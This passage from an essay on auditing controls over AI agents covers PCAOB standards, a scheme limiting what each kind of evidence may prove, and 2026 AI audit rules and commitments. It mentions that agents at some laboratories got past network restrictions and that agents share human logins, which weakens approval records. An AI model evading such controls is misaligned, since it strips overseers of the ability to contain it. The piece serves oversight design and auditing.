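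Four exceptions don't necessarily mean the control failed. The PCAOB accepts that an effective control may have some deviations, and expects the auditor to work out what they imply. It also treats an automated control as generally lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided the controls over the surrounding computer systems are effective. Those controls govern who can change the settings, among other things, so the auditor should look closely at the administrator's access. This concern is similar to Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

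The third question is whether a control would meet its objective if everyone operated it as prescribed, which the PCAOB calls design effectiveness. With shared logins, the merge rule does not meet its objective even if it runs without interruption all year, and repeating the same test would never reveal the problem.

A control can also be well designed but poorly operated, for example when only a person can approve a change but the reviewer approves it without reading it. In guidance for audits of 2013 accounts, the Center for Audit Quality, a body for US audit firms, warned its members that a reviewer's sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that the review was effective (CAQ, 2013). An auditor could ask the reviewer what she checked and look for comments or rejected changes. The company could also plant a faulty change and see whether she catches it.

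### Which claims a piece of evidence may support

In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Christopher Koch proposes settling in advance what each kind of evidence can prove. Every source of evidence gets a profile, *Cap*, which lists the properties it is competent to establish. The system trusts an item of evidence *e* only within that profile:

trusted(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ *Cap*(source(*e*))

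A claim *c* needs a set of properties, *Req*(*c*). The evidence is sufficient if the passing items that support the claim cover all of them:

*Req*(*c*) ⊆ ⋃ trusted(*e*)

No supporting item may record a failure or an error. Without this condition, someone could run an unreliable test five times and submit only the passing result. Even with it, the failures count only if someone records them. The strict version of the scheme rejects the whole item if it claims a property outside its profile.

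For the invoice export, the profiles might look like this:

| Source | What it may establish | What it may not establish |
|---|---|---|
| A test run on the server | This version passed these tests | A person approved the change |
| A trace of the agent's session | The recorded actions took place | The outcome was acceptable |
| A review by a second model | The second model found no fault | An independent organisation checked the work |
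| A signed build attestation | Which source code and tools produced the program | The program meets its requirements |

The claim that another person approved this version requires both human authority and a match with the exact version. GitHub's approval record can establish the match. The record's profile can also include human authority if only people hold the credentials. If agents share people's logins, the profile should leave it out, and the merge stays blocked until another source provides evidence of it.

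Koch also requires the evidence to concern the exact version and policy in question and to be current. A new compiler makes earlier build tests out of date but not an earlier approval of the requirements. Just before the merge, the system checks again that the version, the policy and the approval haven't changed.

Each claim also requires a minimum level of independence from whoever checks it. The lowest level is an agent checking its own work in the same session. The higher levels, in ascending order, are a fresh session, a separate verifier with protected tests, an authenticated party that can't alter the work or the criteria, and, where the rules demand one, a separate qualified person or organisation. A second call to a model does not reach the top two levels just because it uses a different prompt or model.

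The scheme leaves much of the judgement to whoever supplies the profiles. If they let a shared account's approval count as human authority, the formulas will accept it. Koch acknowledges that whoever supplies the profiles and confirms identities must be trustworthy, and that the scheme does not cover wrong requirements or fraud by an authorised person. So far the software has passed tests only on scenarios written for it. Koch plans to compare it with simpler rules, such as accepting the agent's word that it is done or accepting any signed evidence, and to measure how often each lets a bad change through or blocks a good one.

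Other proposals from 2026 state the limits of each claim. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) requires each claim to specify the property it asserts, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions it needs, the threat it addresses and what it does not establish. For a human approval, a fingerprint of the record stored with an outside party can show that nobody has altered the record since a certain time, but not that the reviewer read the code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) similarly notes that a valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the contents are unchanged, but the contents may still be false or incomplete.

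*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) applies this approach to claims that companies commonly make. To support "The agent follows policy P", a company needs the text of the policy, the version in force and records to check against it. If a required field is missing, the verdict is "undecidable" instead of a pass. Like the fifth rule of the invoice example, a rule such as "discloses no identifying information" can't be checked this way because it depends on meaning. To support a claim that logs are complete, the company has to compare them with a second record that the agent doesn't write, though this won't reveal events missing from both.

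### What the rules ask of AI developers

A developer's announcement that its agents run behind an egress proxy is a self-report, even though the proxy may be a mechanical control. The laboratories whose agents got past network restrictions in the 2026 incidents could have described those restrictions in good faith beforehand. An outsider can better judge whether a control works after someone independent has tried to get past it.

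In the European Union, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model itself, through a programming interface or the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer for supplying misleading information or refusing access, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives developers a reason to make their statements accurate. However, evaluating a model would not necessarily show whether the proxy around a developer's internal agents works, because the proxy is part of the developer's network, not the model.

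Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. The audits' findings will depend on the auditors' methods as well as their independence. An auditor might inspect by comparing a developer's safety policy with its internal documents, or test by trying to send data past the proxy.

The Associated Press reported that the six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to internal controls and an external auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, nobody can compel them to carry out any test they promise.

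Also in September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could obtain evidence directly, which is the kind of evidence auditors value most. Until they have done their work, though, the commitment is a statement about the future. Its value will also depend on what the evaluators are allowed to do. If a developer doesn't let them try to bypass a control, they should follow the auditors' rule and report the restriction rather than conclude that the control works.

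*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites a recent NIST document, AI 200-2, which cautions that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". If a developer claims that an evaluation shows an agent catching excessive permissions, the paper asks them to name the exact version tested, compare the result with a trivial baseline and make the test repeatable. Even a good result may not carry over to a new deployment, so a customer who installs the same agent on another network would have to test the controls again there.

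### Checklists and small firms

Detailed requirements for controls can do harm. A law might require every protected branch to have one approval from a second account. That is easy to audit, but the billing company would pass even with shared logins, so it would have little reason to pay for separate accounts. A rule that a person must judge every change is closer to the law's purpose, but auditing it takes interviews and judgement, so two auditors might disagree.

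US financial auditing has had a similar dispute. The PCAOB adopted AS 2201 in 2007 to replace a standard that companies had criticised as costly and too detailed, and in 2010 Congress exempted smaller public companies from the audit of internal controls. The PCAOB now tells auditors to start with what could go seriously wrong, and doesn't require them to test controls whose failure could not reasonably lead to a material error.

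It also lets a small company meet an objective in its own way. A firm with too few staff to separate duties can use an alternative control, and the auditor judges whether it works. If the firm has little formal paperwork, the auditor can combine inquiry with observation or re-performance, but an unsupported statement still isn't enough.

A billing company with two engineers might not always have a second person free to review a change. It could instead ask its accountants to check each export's total against the bank records before using it. This would catch a wrong total but not a telephone number that the export didn't need. The company can also afford the basic live tests, in which an engineer tries to reach an unlisted host, upload code that passes a plain number as `Money`, upload SQL built from strings, and merge without an approval. An outside audit and its documentation would probably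 cost far more, so a regulator worried about small firms could reduce those requirements first and keep the tests.

The largest AI developers can afford auditors, so the burden is a weaker objection in their case. But they can also afford staff whose job is to satisfy whatever list the regulator writes, which makes the objection about checklists stronger.
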